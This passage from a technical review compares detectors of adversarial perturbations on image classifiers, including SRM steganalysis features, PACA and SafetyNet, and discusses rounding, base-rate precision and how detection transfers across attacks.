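| Full PACA | 91.47% | 96.05% |
| Without the image stream | 91.07% | 68.47% |
| Without the gradient stream | 76.19% | 92.16% |
| Averages instead of covariances | 89.36% | 94.23% |
| Without shortcuts | 89.04% | 66.35% |
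| Small network on the classifier's scores only | 75.75% | 60.61% |

The gradient stream contributes nearly all of the detection on DDN, and the image stream contributes most of it on Carlini-Wagner. The attack settings probably explain part of this difference. Chen and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with its confidence setting at 1, so the attack continues until the wrong class is about 2.7 times as probable as the right one. This leaves the classifier more confident than an attack that stops at the boundary does. An attacker could therefore weaken the gradient stream's evidence by going a little further past the boundary, though this would require a larger perturbation. The gradient stream may also raise false alarms on clean photographs that are hard to classify.

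Without shortcuts, PACA did about as badly on Carlini-Wagner as it did without any image stream. This fits the explanation that the perturbation fades as it passes through the layers. But the paper gives only one figure for each version and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of one or two points mean little.

The last row suggests that the gradient contains information beyond the classifier's confidence. A small network given only the classifier's scores, which include its confidence, did much worse than the gradient stream on both attacks. The additional information presumably comes from the pattern of the gradient across the image.

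### Data, speed, interpretability and access

Networks that learn their own filters need more training data than networks with fixed filters. Chaumont reports that people had trained fixed-filter networks on about 4,000 pairs of cover and stego images, whereas SRNet needs more than 15,000 pairs and considerable skill in setting its starting values. Bonnet and colleagues had only slightly more than 15,000 pairs, so they increased the variety by randomly mirroring and rotating them. This assumes that mirroring and rotation leave the statistics of natural images roughly unchanged, and SPAM and SRM rely on much the same assumption when they merge features. Defenders can ease a shortage of data by running an attack on clean photographs to produce as many attacked images as they like.

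Subtle attacks also make networks harder to train. Bonnet and colleagues mention that steganalysis networks need curriculum learning, which starts with easy examples. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest starting PACA from a model that already detects large perturbations.

SRNet is slow to train. Bonnet and colleagues went through their training set 180 times, or about 5.6 million images counting repeats. A linear classifier needs each image's features extracted only once, and training it then takes comparatively little computation. For a new image, nearly all the computation goes into extracting the features, since the weighted sum takes almost no time.

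| Detector | Work for each new image | Gradients of the protected classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier or ensemble on SRM | 34,671 features | Not needed |
| The same on ESRM, for FGSM | 100 gradients, then 34,671 features | Needed |
| SRNet | One pass through a large network | Not needed |
| Gao and colleagues | SRM residuals and two streams | Not needed |
| PACA | One gradient and two streams | Needed |

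A linear classifier is the easiest to inspect, since each feature has one weight and the analyst can list the cells that contributed most to an alarm. But the weights are harder to interpret. In the two-feature example, b has a negative weight, so a reader might conclude that the attack lowers b, when it doesn't change b. With thousands of related features, many weights will be similarly misleading. SRNet's learned channels don't correspond to named statistics. PACA at least gives separate scores for the pixels and the gradient, so an analyst can check which one caused an alarm.

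Even detectors that need no gradients for new images have to learn from adversarial examples, which come from attacking a classifier. A defender who cannot attack the protected network could attack a similar one instead. The detector's performance would then depend on how closely the perturbations it was trained on resemble the ones that real attackers use.

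## The main experiment: four known attacks on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues compared the four feature sets, SPAM, ESPAM, SRM and ESRM, on ordinary photographs. They trained FLD ensembles on each feature set and tested each ensemble on the same attack it was trained on, so these are all matched tests.

### Images, attacks and detectors

Liu and colleagues randomly selected 40,000 photographs from ImageNet and attacked each one to change how VGG-16, a pretrained convolutional network, classified it. They trained the detectors on 25,000 of the photographs and their attacked versions, kept 5,000 for validation and tested on the other 10,000. They presented the work at CVPR in June 2019, but the figures below come from the 2018 preprint.

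All four attacks were untargeted. FGSM and IGSM used epsilons of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and IGSM changed each pixel by one grey level per step. DeepFool minimised the L2 norm of the perturbation. Carlini-Wagner used a confidence setting of 0, so its objective did not reward changing an image further once the label had changed.

A separate detector was trained for each attack, and apparently for each epsilon too. The clean test images were the same throughout, but SPAM correctly passed 94.9% of them in the FGSM test at epsilon 2 and 97.1% in the test at epsilon 8. A single detector with a fixed threshold would have passed the same share both times.

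Here are the percentages of clean and adversarial test images that each detector classified correctly, with the clean figure first. Random guessing would give 50 / 50.

| Attack | SPAM | ESPAM | SRM | ESRM | RBF-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 2 | 94.9 / 94.3 | 97.3 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.9 | 98.1 / 98.1 | 83.4 / 82.6 |
| FGSM, epsilon 8 | 97.1 / 97.1 | 98.7 / 98.1 | 98.9 / 99.0 | 99.3 / 99.4 | 94.9 / 95.4 |
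| IGSM, epsilon 2 | 94.0 / 94.1 | 97.1 / 96.4 | 96.7 / 97.0 | 97.1 / 97.2 | 77.5 / 79.8 |
| IGSM, epsilon 8 | 96.1 / 96.0 | 97.6 / 97.5 | 98.0 / 98.1 | 98.8 / 98.8 | 93.6 / 93.3 |
| DeepFool | 85.5 / 84.8 | 88.7 / 86.3 | 94.5 / 94.9 | 95.0 / 95.3 | 58.4 / 60.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.6 / 67.8 | 80.3 / 83.0 | 88.1 / 90.9 | 92.3 / 93.4 | 53.3 / 51.9 |

(RBF-SVM is a rival detector that reads the classifier's internal activity instead of the pixels.)

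With 10,000 test images of each kind, chance could move a figure near 92% by about half a point either way. ESRM's average lead over SRM on FGSM and IGSM is 0.3 to 0.7 points. A lead that small would be doubtful in a single test, but ESRM led at all eight settings.

### Larger perturbations are easier to detect

Detection accuracy generally rises with the size of the perturbation. The standard input for VGG-16, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, contains about 150,000 values. The weakest FGSM setting changes each value by 2 grey levels, which gives an L2 norm of about 3 on the 0 to 1 scale. This is several times larger than the changes DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner made in Rony and colleagues' experiments.

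IGSM was slightly harder to detect than FGSM at the same epsilon, as expected from an attack that distorts the image less. Quadrupling epsilon helped surprisingly little, raising SPAM's average accuracy on FGSM only from 94.6% to 97.1%. This is probably because the features cover a limited range. If two equal neighbouring pixels change by 2 in opposite directions, their difference is already too large for SPAM to count, so changing them by 8 adds nothing.

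Carlini-Wagner made slightly larger changes than DeepFool in Rony and colleagues' measurements, so size doesn't explain why it was so much harder to detect. The attacks may have behaved differently on VGG-16, or Liu and colleagues may have used different settings, but their paper doesn't report the norms of the perturbations. An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to detect, unless the paper also gives the attack's settings and the size of its changes.

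SRM's additional features help most against subtle attacks. Averaged over clean and adversarial images, SRM led SPAM by about 3 points on FGSM at epsilon 2, by 9.5 on DeepFool and by 21 on Carlini-Wagner. ESPAM nearly matched plain SRM on FGSM and IGSM but trailed it by 7 points on DeepFool and 8 on Carlini-Wagner.

### How much the weighting helps

Liu and colleagues write that the modification probability map improved SPAM by more than 15 percent on the Carlini-Wagner attack. This is true for adversarial images, where the detection rate rose by 15.2 points. The share of clean images classified correctly rose by 10.7 points, so average accuracy rose by 12.9 points.

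In percentage points, the weighting helped most on Carlini-Wagner, where the plain features were weakest. But a weak detector also has more errors to remove. Comparing the average error rates with and without the map gives a different picture:

| Attack | SPAM to ESPAM | Errors removed | SRM to ESRM | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 2 | 5.4% to 2.9% | 47% | 2.3% to 1.9% | 17% |
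| IGSM, epsilon 2 | 5.9% to 3.3% | 45% | 3.2% to 2.9% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 14.8% to 12.5% | 16% | 5.3% to 4.9% | 8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 31.3% to 18.4% | 41% | 10.5% to 7.1% | 32% |

The map removed a little under half of SPAM's errors on three of the attacks but only a sixth on DeepFool. If the map worked by locating the changed pixels, detection should have improved most on DeepFool and least on FGSM.

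The results fit better with the idea that the map itself differs between clean and attacked images. They aren't conclusive, because DeepFool's map comes from one run of the attack while the others average over 100 target classes, so DeepFool's may be noisier.

Liu and colleagues also don't state whether they computed the maps for the attacked test pictures from those pictures or from the clean originals. If they used the originals, the ESPAM and ESRM figures depend on information that no defender would have, and the map would have been the same for the clean and attacked versions of a picture. The choice doesn't affect the SPAM and SRM figures.

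### The rival detector

The RBF-SVM comes from Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*. Their hypothesis was that adversarial images produce unusual patterns of activity in the late layers of a classifier. The detector takes one of these layers and compares each unit's output with a threshold, which turns the layer into a code of zeros and ones. (A finer version uses four levels.) A support vector machine then compares the code c with codes cᵢ from its training images:

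$$f(c) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|c-c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b$$

Here yᵢ marks each training image as clean or adversarial, αᵢ is its learned weight, b is a constant and σ sets how close a match has to be. For binary codes, the squared distance is the number of units that differ. If σ² is 10, a training code that differs in 10 places has its weight multiplied by 0.61, and one that differs in 100 places by 0.007, so only close matches have much influence.

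This detector did fairly well on strong FGSM and IGSM attacks but little better than guessing on Carlini-Wagner. This is probably because, as Lu and colleagues had already found, images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence tend to have more abnormal activity, while DeepFool changes an image just enough to alter its label. They also thought that having more categories makes it easier for DeepFool to find a wrong label without producing abnormal activity, and ImageNet has 1,000.

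SafetyNet therefore has a second check, which Liu and colleagues don't mention using. It divides the probability of the second most likely class by that of the most likely one, and rejects the image if the ratio is above a limit, set at 0.5 for ImageNet. In Lu and colleagues' test with VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16, the check rejected 11% of clean images and 95.5% of images from a version of DeepFool designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

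The check should also work against Carlini-Wagner with a confidence setting of 0, because that attack stops where the top two classes have nearly equal scores, which puts the ratio close to 1. If the check rejected 95% of those images and 11% of clean ones, its average accuracy would be 92%, compared with ESRM's 92.9%, and the defender would need only the classifier's output. It might well do worse, as Chen and colleagues' small network did on DDN when it had only the classifier's scores. An attacker could also get past the check by raising the confidence setting. Still, the complete SafetyNet might have scored considerably higher than the 53.3 / 51.9 in the table.

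Failed attacks may also have hurt the RBF-SVM's results. Liu and colleagues made 40,000 adversarial images from 40,000 photographs, so they seem to have kept every attempt, and they report no success rates. FGSM with an epsilon of 2 often fails, and a failed attack may leave the classifier's activity looking normal, giving the RBF-SVM little to detect. SPAM and SRM should detect failed FGSM attacks about as well as successful ones, because the perturbation is the same size. Failed attacks can't explain the RBF-SVM's poor results on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which nearly always succeed.

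Liu and colleagues chose this rival detector by ruling out those that work only on small images or fail against Carlini-Wagner. They also ruled out detectors that use a second neural network, because an attacker can fool both networks. That reason concerns attackers who know about the detector, but none of the attacks in this experiment took any detector into account. A network trained on the same 25,000 pairs of images would have been a natural comparison. Without one, the experiment can't show whether hand-designed statistics detect these attacks better than learned ones.

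### Conditions outside the experiment

Each detector was tested only on the attack it was trained on, so the results don't show how well any of them handles an unfamiliar attack. Lu and colleagues regarded that ability as one of SafetyNet's main strengths. When they trained it on an attack that limits L∞ and tested it on others, its accuracy on ImageNet fell relatively little.

All the attacked images were made against VGG-16. SPAM and SRM don't use the classifier, but the perturbations they detect depend on it, and another network might be sensitive to smoother changes that leave smaller residuals. With ESPAM and ESRM, the defender also needs the classifier to compute the map.

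All the photographs came from ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly JPEG files from the web. The detector might flag more clean pictures if they came from a noisier source, such as a scanner. It might also miss more attacks on a website that recompresses uploads, because recompression would remove part of an attack's fine detail before the detector received the image. Liu and colleagues tested neither case.

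Lu and colleagues' results on a different task show how much compression can matter. They trained a network to determine whether a photograph and a depth map, which records the distance to each point, show the same real scene. It detected 91.8% of the fakes in its ordinary test set, but only 36.4% of fakes made with low-quality JPEG compression, which was absent from its training.

Liu and colleagues also omit some details needed to repeat the experiment, such as how they resized the pictures and handled the three colour channels.

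### What the accuracy means when attacks are rare

Half of the test images were adversarial, a far larger share than in most real uses. What matters to whoever handles the alarms is the precision, meaning the share of flagged images that really are adversarial. If π is the share of all images that are adversarial, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

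where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. ESRM caught 93.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the clean ones. In a stream of 100,000 images with one in 1,000 adversarial, it would catch 93 attacks but also flag about 7,660 clean images, so only 1.2% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

The result is better for stronger attacks, but not by enough to make a typical alarm trustworthy:

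| ESRM tested on | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is adversarial | Precision if 1 in 100 is adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 8 | 12.6% | 59% |
| FGSM, epsilon 2 | 4.9% | 34% |
| DeepFool | 1.9% | 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.2% | 11% |

Catching more attacks would hardly improve precision. If ESRM caught every Carlini-Wagner image with the same false positive rate, precision would rise only to 1.3% when one image in 1,000 is adversarial. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about detecting break-ins to computer systems. In his example, two intrusions a day leave traces in 20 of a million log records. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only to about 58%.

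If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, ESRM's false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, 82 times lower than it is, for half of its Carlini-Wagner alarms to be real. A stricter threshold could achieve this, but ESRM would miss more attacks. The ensemble's training minimises the total error, so 92.9% is probably close to the best average accuracy at any threshold. In that case, the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives can be at most about 86%. It could be much lower, but Liu and colleagues don't give the ROC curve needed to check.

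The false positive rate rises if the defender doesn't know which attack to expect and runs several detectors, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The four ESRM detectors for FGSM and IGSM at epsilon 2, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have false positive rates of 1.9%, 2.9%, 5.0% and 7.7%. If the defender flags an image whenever any of the four does, the combined rate would be between 7.7%, if their false positives overlapped as much as possible, and 17.5%, if they never overlapped. Even if the detectors caught every attack, only 0.6% to 1.3% of the flagged images would be adversarial when one image in 1,000 is.

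Detectors for other kinds of deceptive media have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, but only 13% of an ensemble's would be, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, and suggests that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the base rate among the cases checked. A defender could similarly check only images where a wrong label would do serious harm, which would raise the base rate if attackers concentrate on those images.

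The importance of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged images. In Liu and colleagues' proposal, they go to a second defence that tries to recover the right label. With the Carlini-Wagner detector, about 7.8% of all images would go there, nearly all of them clean. This would require extra computation, and it would produce some wrong labels if the second defence is less accurate on clean images. If a person inspected the flagged images instead, they would look at about 83 for every real attack they found.

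## Re-tests: subtler attacks, rounded pixels and attacks absent from training

Liu and colleagues trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on, and they didn't report whether the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images had whole-number pixel values. Later studies tested SRM and related detectors on smaller perturbations, on properly rounded images and on attacks missing from the training data. SRM generally did worse in these tests, but the findings conflict on which attacks are hard to detect.

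### What rounding does to a weak perturbation

Attack programs usually calculate with fractions. A program may change a pixel from 146 to 146.3, but an ordinary image file can store only whole numbers. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from 2019 computer-vision conferences. In 88% of them, the attack's output was not a valid image.

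Some researchers assume that the attacker can feed fractional pixel values into the network, and the organisers of a 2017 competition explicitly allowed it. Bonnet and colleagues object that even an attacker with a perfect copy of the network still has to upload an image file to the real one. Dividing the pixel values by 255 turns them into fractions but still leaves only 256 possible values. They remark that checking whether the input had whole-number pixels would block most published attacks.

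Rounding pixel values to the nearest whole number often destroys the attack. The effect of rounding is clearest for FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount, epsilon. If epsilon is below 0.5 grey levels, rounding restores every pixel to its original value. If it is between 0.5 and 1, rounding enlarges every change to a full grey level.

For other attacks, Bonnet and colleagues modelled the perturbation as random noise with an L2 norm of ρ grey levels, spread over n pixel values. When the changes are large, rounding adds some noise of its own, and the expected squared norm afterwards is

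$$E(D^2) = \rho^2 + \frac{n}{12}$$

This formula fails for weak perturbations. When ρ²/n is below about 0.08 (a typical change of 0.28 grey levels), rounding shrinks the perturbation. DeepFool's average norm in Rony and colleagues' ImageNet experiments corresponds to a typical change of 0.19 grey levels. If those changes followed a normal distribution, fewer than 1% would exceed half a grey level and survive rounding. Real attacks concentrate their changes more than random noise does, so more would survive, but often not enough for the attack to work. In Bonnet and colleagues' experiments on the ResNet-18 classifier, simple rounding ruined FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

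They therefore proposed choosing the direction of rounding separately for each value. If the attack raises a value by 0.3, the method can round the change to 0, which keeps the picture closer to the original, or to 1, which may help to preserve the wrong label. It minimises the squared change plus λ times a loss that is negative when the image fools the classifier. If g is the slope of that loss for this value, the method rounds up only when λg is −1 or lower. With λ = 10, it rounds up for a slope of −0.2 but not for −0.05. It then searches for the smallest λ that still produces a wrong label, which took at most 18 runs of the classifier per image. This kept PGD and Carlini-Wagner nearly as effective as before rounding.

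This rounding turns many fractional changes into fewer changes of one full level, the kind SRM was designed to detect.

Unrounded images could give SRM an unrealistic clue, one that saving the image as an ordinary file would remove. Clean pixels are whole numbers, so a residual can be exactly 1, which is halfway between two bins when the step size is 2. In the earlier example, such residuals always went into bin 1. If a fractional change lowers the residual to 0.99, it goes into bin 0 instead. If the software reads fractional values, a perturbation of a hundredth of a grey level could therefore move a large share of the residuals into a different bin.

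### Detectors that trained only on FGSM

In their study of steganalysis, Bonnet and colleagues attacked EfficientNet-b0, a newer classifier than the VGG-16 that Liu and colleagues used. They trained three detectors on 15,651 pairs of clean and FGSM images. For each image they raised epsilon gradually until the label changed, so the detectors trained on roughly the weakest FGSM perturbations that worked. They tested the detectors on FGSM and on three attacks absent from training: DDN, Carlini-Wagner and a version of PGD that limits the L2 norm. DDN includes its own rounding step, and they rounded the images from the other attacks with the method above.

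These are the true positive rates at 5% false positives:

| Attack | Mean L2, grey levels | Mean L2, 0 to 1 scale | SRM | SCRMQ1 | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 1.12 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD (L2) | 84 | 0.33 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97 | 0.38 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 0.73 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

The test set had 1,000 photographs. Each row covers attacked versions of about 700 of them, leaving out those that the classifier mislabelled before the attack and those where the attack failed. Chance could move SRM's figures by three or four points and SRNet's by about two, so SRNet's results on the four attacks are not measurably different.

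The transfer from FGSM is impressive. A rounded perturbation with an L2 norm of 84 can change at most about 7,100 of an image's 150,528 values, or 5%. SRNet detected images with such perturbations as often as it detected FGSM images with more than three times the norm, and SRM did only seven points worse on them than on the FGSM images.

SCRMQ1 beat SRM by 11 to 16 points with about half as many features. SRM used only the luminance, while SCRMQ1 also compared the colour channels, so these attacks probably disturb the relations between colours.

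Detection rates fell when the attacked classifier was a version of EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples, from 93.3% to 87.5% for SRNet and from 81.2% to 76.4% for SCRMQ1. They fell even though PGD needed larger changes to fool this version, with a mean L2 of 112 instead of 84. The drop fits the earlier evidence that attacks on such networks produce smoother perturbations, though Bonnet and colleagues didn't measure how smooth theirs were.

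SRM performs much worse here than in Liu and colleagues' tests. Bonnet and colleagues gave two possible explanations, subtler attacks and rounding. For FGSM, subtler attacks look like the better explanation. Liu and colleagues' weakest FGSM perturbations had an L2 norm of about 776 grey levels, compared with 286 here. Liu and colleagues also used whole-number epsilons, so their FGSM images had no fractional pixels that could have made them easier to detect.

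Rounding may have contributed to the gap on Carlini-Wagner, but some of the gap comes from how the two groups scored their detectors. Liu and colleagues' SRM detector had an average accuracy of 89.5% on this attack and flagged 11.9% of the clean images. If no other threshold gives a better accuracy, its true positive rate at 5% false positives is at most 84%. Bonnet and colleagues' detector reached 68.8% at the same false positive rate, but it had never trained on Carlini-Wagner, had fewer training images and ignored colour. Neither group compared rounded and unrounded versions of the same attack, so the effect of rounding on these results is unknown.

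### SRM against attacks that change very little

Chen and colleagues compared SRM with PACA, their network, which has one stream for the image and one for the classifier's gradient. They attacked ResNet-34 on ImageNet and VGG-16 on Caltech-256, which has 30,607 photographs in 256 categories. They used only attacks that succeeded. PGD had an epsilon of 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale, or nearly 8 grey levels. They label one attack SF, presumably SparseFool, which changes few pixels.

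These are the accuracies in matched tests:

| Attack | SRM, ImageNet | PACA, ImageNet | SRM, Caltech-256 | PACA, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.68% | 99.32% | 99.78% | 99.32% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 87.24% | 96.05% | 97.59% | 97.97% |
| EAD | 74.82% | 89.22% | 83.48% | 90.71% |
| DDN | 65.62% | 91.47% | 78.10% | 97.29% |
| SF | 53.39% | 98.30% | 82.82% | 97.19% |

On ImageNet, SRM was almost perfect on PGD and barely better than guessing on SF. SRM is likely to do poorly on sparse attacks because of its design. Suppose an attack changes 200 isolated pixels in a 224 by 224 image. With the three-pixel filter from the earlier examples, each change affects six horizontal runs of four residuals, so at most 1,200 of the 49,504 horizontal runs would differ, or 2.4%. The changes might be enormous, and their size is the most obvious sign of a sparse attack, but SRM's coarse bins hide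 it. A network that takes the image itself as input can learn to detect a single out-of-place pixel.

Like SRM, the three other detectors in the comparison did poorly on the four subtler attacks, scoring between 54% and 70% on ImageNet. One checks whether the classifier's output changes when the image is simplified, and the other two look for unusual activity inside the classifier. SRM beat all three on Carlini-Wagner and EAD, but came third of the four detectors on DDN and last on SF.

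SRM did better on Caltech-256 than on ImageNet for every attack, with a gain of 29 points on SF. The size of the perturbation can't explain the 10-point gain on Carlini-Wagner, because the mean L2 norms were almost the same (0.143 on ImageNet and 0.146 on Caltech-256). Both the photographs and the attacked classifier differed, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

A later detector keeps the idea of filtering out the picture but prepares the image differently. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features*, first stretch the contrast within a small window that slides over the image. In a patch of sky with values from 180 to 183, this can turn differences of one grey level into differences of dozens. It amplifies the camera's own noise too, so the detector still has to learn to tell the two apart. They then apply a high-pass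 filter that multiplies each frequency by

$$H = \frac{1}{1+(D_0/D)^4}$$

Here D is the frequency and D₀ the cut-off. The filter passes half of a wave at the cut-off, 94% of one at twice that frequency and 6% of one at half of it. An ordinary image classifier, retrained for this task, then labels the filter's output clean or adversarial. Yin and colleagues report accuracies above 99% on FGSM and PGD, and above 96% on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Like SRM, this detector should have difficulty with low-frequency attacks.

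### Attacks missing from training

Chen and colleagues also tested every detector on the attacks it hadn't trained on. SRM's accuracy was often around 50% on both image collections. PACA transferred much better, especially after training on SF or EAD. Bonnet and colleagues' SRM detector, by contrast, did about as well on unfamiliar attacks as on FGSM.

The two groups may disagree partly because they set the threshold differently. Suppose a detector gives clean images an average score of 0 and images from a strong attack an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Training would put the threshold near 5. A subtler attack that the detector has never met produces an average score of 3:

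| Threshold | Clean images flagged | Subtle attacks caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, from training | almost none | 2% | 51% |
| 1.64, for 5% false positives | 5% | 91% | 93% |

The scores are the same in both rows. Bonnet and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 5%, which resembles the second row. Chen and colleagues report accuracy, presumably at the threshold the detector learned in training, as in the first row. Some of the results near 50% could therefore come from detectors that rank the images well but have a badly placed threshold. AUCs would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues don't report them for these tests.

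The strength of the training attack also matters. Chen and colleagues' PGD changed pixels by up to 8 grey levels, whereas Bonnet and colleagues' FGSM typically changed them by about 0.7, much closer to the subtle attacks in their test. Training on a somewhat stronger attack may help a linear classifier, because its weights depend on the difference between the average clean image and the average attacked image, which is easier to estimate when the attack is stronger. This works only if the subtler attack shifts the features in a similar direction.

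*Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives more detailed transfer results. Their two-stream network uses three of SRM's filters rather than its 34,671 features, and they also tested the filtered "noise" stream on its own. They attacked VGG-16 with an epsilon of 8 out of 255, using a total of 500 test photographs from ten ImageNet categories. Besides attacks already described, they used MIM, an iterated attack that carries over some momentum from earlier steps, and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs.

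The noise stream's results depended heavily on the training attack. Each cell gives the true positive rate and then the AUC:

| Tested on | Trained on PGD | Trained on MIM | Trained on BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2%, 0.957 | 85.0%, 0.931 | 11.2%, 0.502 |
| MIM | 92.5%, 0.960 | 83.6%, 0.946 | 13.4%, 0.511 |
| PGD | 99.8%, 0.964 | 41.4%, 0.549 | 16.7%, 0.507 |
| SPSA | 90.3%, 0.934 | 51.1%, 0.660 | 11.4%, 0.543 |
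| BIM | 91.2%, 0.963 | 64.2%, 0.751 | 15.6%, 0.528 |

The stream trained on BIM failed on BIM itself, so the last column doesn't really show a failure to transfer. BIM images do carry a detectable signal, since the stream trained on PGD caught 91% of them, but the stream trained on BIM apparently didn't learn to detect it. Gao and colleagues measured total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and found that BIM raised it by only 8% on ImageNet, compared with 15% for PGD and 21% for FGSM. A signal this weak makes training harder, but the tables give only one result for each combination, so the failure may also be due to an unlucky training run.

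The threshold problem appears in these results too. After training on MIM, the stream that takes the ordinary image as input detected only 51% of PGD attacks, although its AUC was 0.949. A lower threshold would have improved its detection rate a great deal. The noise stream had an AUC of only 0.549 on the same test, so no threshold would have made it a reliable detector.

Combining the streams made detection transfer more reliably between attacks. The full network detected at least 94% of the images from each attack after training on PGD, but still only 64% to 70% after training on BIM.

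Gao and colleagues then made attacks against other classifiers, without retraining the detectors. These are the noise stream's AUCs after training on PGD against VGG-16:

| Attacked classifier | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.808 |
| MobileNet | 0.878 | 0.947 | 0.750 |
| Inception v3 | 0.707 | 0.943 | 0.575 |

FGSM with a fixed epsilon makes perturbations of almost the same size whichever network it attacks, so the drop from 0.957 to 0.707 must come mainly from differences in their pattern. Detection of PGD may have held up because the attack's random starting point leaves similar noise in the image for every classifier, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

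SRM's filters helped most with weak perturbations. Gao and colleagues trained both streams at an epsilon of 8 and tested them at 2. The noise stream's AUCs were 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.76 for the ordinary image stream. The noise stream's true positive rates were 80% to 89%, but the paper doesn't give the false positive rate. For PGD, the true positive rate was 88.8% and the AUC was 0.826. If the ROC curve is concave, as is usual, the detector must have flagged at least 24% of the clean images.

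### Why DDN was easy in one study and hard in another

SRM's best result in Bonnet and colleagues' study was on DDN, which was its second-worst attack in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Bonnet and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SRM's result on DDN | 79.5% | 65.6% |
| Measure | True positives at 5% false positives | Accuracy |
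| Attacked classifier | EfficientNet-b0 | ResNet-34 |
| Training attack | FGSM | DDN |
| Mean L2 of DDN, 0 to 1 scale | 0.73 | Not given |
| Whole-number pixels | Yes | Not stated |

The size of the disagreement is hard to see because the results use different measures. Catching 79.5% of attacks at 5% false positives means an accuracy of 87% on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If 65.6% was the best accuracy Chen and colleagues' detector could reach, it could have caught at most 36% of DDN images at 5% false positives.

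The size of the perturbation probably explains part of this. Bonnet and colleagues' DDN images had about twice the mean norm that Rony and colleagues reported for ImageNet. An image at Bonnet and colleagues' mean norm can differ from the original in up to 23% of its values, compared with under 6% for an image of the same size at Rony and colleagues' norm. In their paper on rounding, Bonnet and colleagues found that DDN performed poorly with a limited number of steps, and thought that rounding at every step interfered with its control over the size of the perturbation.

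But size can't be the whole explanation unless Chen and colleagues' DDN was subtler still. Bonnet and colleagues' SRM detector caught 65% of PGD images, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%, at a mean norm of only 0.33. The attacked classifier may also matter. PGD needed changes of similar size to fool ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0 (mean norms of 81 and 88 grey levels), but Gao and colleagues' results show that perturbations of equal size can be much easier to detect when they target one network than another. Chen and colleagues' detector may also have performed worse because it was trained on such a weak signal. Nobody can separate these explanations using the published figures, because all the conditions differed between the two studies.

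Rounding might also explain why SRM reached 87% on Carlini-Wagner in Chen and colleagues' results but only 66% on DDN. The 87% is surprising because the Carlini-Wagner changes were small, with a mean L2 norm of 0.143. If that is on the 0 to 1 scale, a rounded image at this norm could differ from the original in at most about 1,300 values, fewer than 1%. DDN can round its own output, whereas Carlini-Wagner leaves fractions unless someone adds a rounding step. If Chen and colleagues gave SRM the fractional values, the half-way residuals described above could have exposed Carlini-Wagner but not DDN. Saving all the clean and attacked images in the same 8-bit format and retraining SRM would test this. If accuracy on Carlini-Wagner then fell sharply, it would mean that SRM had been detecting fractions that 8-bit image files cannot store.

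## Comparisons with smaller sets of image statistics

SRM computes 34,671 statistics for each image, but its results on subtle attacks were still uneven. Several newer detectors also classify images using simple statistics, but they use far fewer, and one uses just a single statistic. If these detectors work as well, most of SRM's statistics are unnecessary for this task. Researchers have rarely tested SRM and a smaller set on the same images, so most of the evidence comes from where each newer detector succeeds and fails.

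### One statistic

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, reduces an image to a single number, which compares the differences between neighbouring pixels with the pixel values themselves. In simplified form, it is

$$T(x) = \frac{\sum (\text{differences between neighbouring pixels})^2}{\sum (\text{pixel values})^2}$$

Corbino calculates the differences with "mimetic" operators, which can use more than two pixels at a time and are as accurate at the image's border as in its interior. The detector flags an image if T is above a threshold set from clean images alone, so it needs no adversarial examples or access to the classifier.

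Corbino tested it on one standard photograph of peppers, using an epsilon of 16 out of 255 to attack SqueezeNet, a small network. The network labelled the peppers a doormat after FGSM and a maraca after PGD. FGSM raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the operator, and PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. Adding a smooth wave with the same maximum pixel change altered T by less than 1%. The wave repeats only about every 114 pixels, so it alters the difference between neighbouring pixels by at most 0.9 grey levels, whereas FGSM can alter it by 32.

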